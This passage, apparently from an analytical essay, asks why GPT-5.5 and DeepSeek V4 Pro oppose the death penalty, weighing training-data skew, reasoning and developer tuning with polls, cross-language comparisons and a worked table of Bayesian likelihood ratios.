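The breakdown by party is the best reason to doubt that knowledge explains the writers' view. Support is 24 points lower among Democrats with a postgraduate degree than among Democrats with a high-school education, but the same gap among Republicans is only 6 points. If education lowered support by teaching people facts about the death penalty, support should have fallen substantially in both parties. This looks more like educated Democrats adopting one another's opinions. Marshall's exception offers another explanation, since Republicans may more often want retribution, and facts about deterrence would not change that. The missing evidence is a survey that tests what people know about the death penalty and records their education, party and opinion, together with an experiment that follows a national sample for several years.

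### Countries where support is high

Japan still carries out executions, and in a 2019 government survey about 80 per cent of respondents called the death penalty unavoidable. The alternative was abolition, so the figure probably includes people with serious doubts. A model that copied Japanese public opinion would usually defend the penalty when asked in Japanese, while one that copied English text would usually give the same answer in English and Japanese.

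The evidence doesn't include models' answers to this question in Japanese, Chinese, Arabic or any other language of a country where support is high, or a profile of the people who write in those languages. The closest evidence is about other subjects. *Model Audit* found that newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, still describe Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. China uses the death penalty and its official media defend it, so both models might be less critical of executions in Chinese. The evaluator should again name the country in the question, because a model may rate American courts as more or less reliable than Chinese ones.

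### Tuning and the models' reasons

A model can come to oppose the death penalty even if its developer has no policy on executions. If it is tuned to avoid causing harm, it may also object to killing prisoners. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* adds that companies sell the same model in Houston, Nairobi and Tokyo, so they may tune it towards views that look moderate internationally but liberal in the United States. Opposition to the death penalty is one such view, since much of the world considers it moderate.

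Developers may also have deliberately tuned their models on this one issue. The Decoder reports that Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on trans rights, in line with Elon Musk's public position, and suspects that someone intervened. Deliberate tuning is less likely to explain DeepSeek's answer, because a Chinese company has no obvious motive to train its model against a punishment its government uses. DeepSeek's model could still have picked up the view from English text or from the output of American models. OpenAI told Schaul that it builds ChatGPT to be objective by default and that it could not reproduce the Post's results.

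This case lacks answers to the same question from the base versions of these models. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-5.5. DeepSeek has released base versions of some earlier models, such as V3, so an evaluator could at least compare one of those with its tuned version.

Schaul's article doesn't quote either model's answer, but Harrison quotes an answer on the same side from the earlier study, generated by a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer was that execution gives people no second chance, and that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and Americans who read it saw it as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides.

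These are common arguments, so the model could easily have copied them. An evaluator can still test whether they affected the verdict. If the objection is that a prisoner gets no second chance, the model should also express doubts about life imprisonment without parole. If another model's objection is the risk of killing an innocent person, the evaluator can stipulate that the murderer's guilt is beyond doubt and see whether the objection weakens. The evaluator should also test models that defend the penalty. If a model appeals to deterrence, its support should weaken when the evaluator stipulates that executions deter nobody. Results of these tests are missing for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

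### Combining the results

Four explanations remain: pure skew, inherited refinement, own refinement and tuning by the developer. The evaluator can start by giving each a probability of 25 per cent, then adjust the probabilities to fit the evidence. The numbers that follow are illustrative judgments, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones.

Some of the steps above overlap, so they shouldn't each get a separate likelihood ratio. The forecasts by education and by party use the same respondents, and education's effect on opinion appears mostly among Democrats, so they are largely one piece of evidence. Suppose the Pew forecast favours own refinement over pure skew by a ratio of 2.5. Counting education, party and religion as three independent results of that strength would give a ratio of about 16 (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). Starting from even odds, the probability of own refinement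 would then be 94 per cent instead of 71. The agreement between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro should also count as roughly one result, since the two probably learned from much of the same text. The reruns and news reports of the Post's test add no new models or questions.

The tests with missing data get a ratio of 1, so they don't change the probabilities. The two remaining pieces of evidence are the models' answer, judged against the forecast, and the research on information.

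On Pew's figures, most of the writers favour the death penalty, so a model that copied them would probably not argue for abolition. The table still gives a probability of 0.2 that it would, because campaigners may write more than other people. On Gallup's figures, that probability is 0.8. Under own refinement, it is 0.5 with either poll, because the procedure makes no assumption about where better reasoning would lead. Under tuning, it is 0.6, because training a model to avoid harm makes it more likely to argue for abolition, but training it to be neutral makes it less likely to.

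The research on information is evidence only about how the writers reached their view, so it helps distinguish inherited refinement from pure skew. An evaluator who gives weight to the fact that Bohm's students went back to their old opinions might give inherited refinement a ratio of 0.5 against pure skew. An evaluator who thinks the students' first change shows what informed people believe, and that they changed back only because they forgot what they had learned, might give it a ratio of 2.

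| Explanation | Probability of the models' answer, by Pew | Probability of the models' answer, by Gallup | Verdict with Pew and a ratio of 0.5 | Verdict with Gallup and a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure skew | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14% | 23% |
| Inherited refinement | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7% | 46% |
| Own refinement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 36% | 14% |
| Tuning by the developer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 43% | 17% |

For the first verdict, the evaluator multiplies inherited refinement's 0.2 by 0.5 to get 0.1 and leaves the other three numbers unchanged. The total is then 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.4, and tuning's share is 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or 43 per cent. For the second verdict, inherited refinement's number is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, out of a total of 3.5.

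Tuning is the most likely explanation in one case and inherited refinement in the other, although the models' answers are the same in both. A third evaluator who preferred Gallup's poll but gave inherited refinement a ratio of 0.5 would find pure skew the most likely, at 35 per cent. No explanation reaches 50 per cent in any of the three cases.

The choice of poll matters so much only because the poll stands in for the writers' opinions. Counting the documents for and against capital punishment in an open collection such as Dolma 3 would measure those opinions directly, and would be cheap compared with a new survey. If most of the documents that took a side opposed the death penalty, an evaluator who trusted Pew would have to raise the 0.2 for a model trained on that text. If most defended it, an evaluator who trusted Gallup would have to lower the 0.8.
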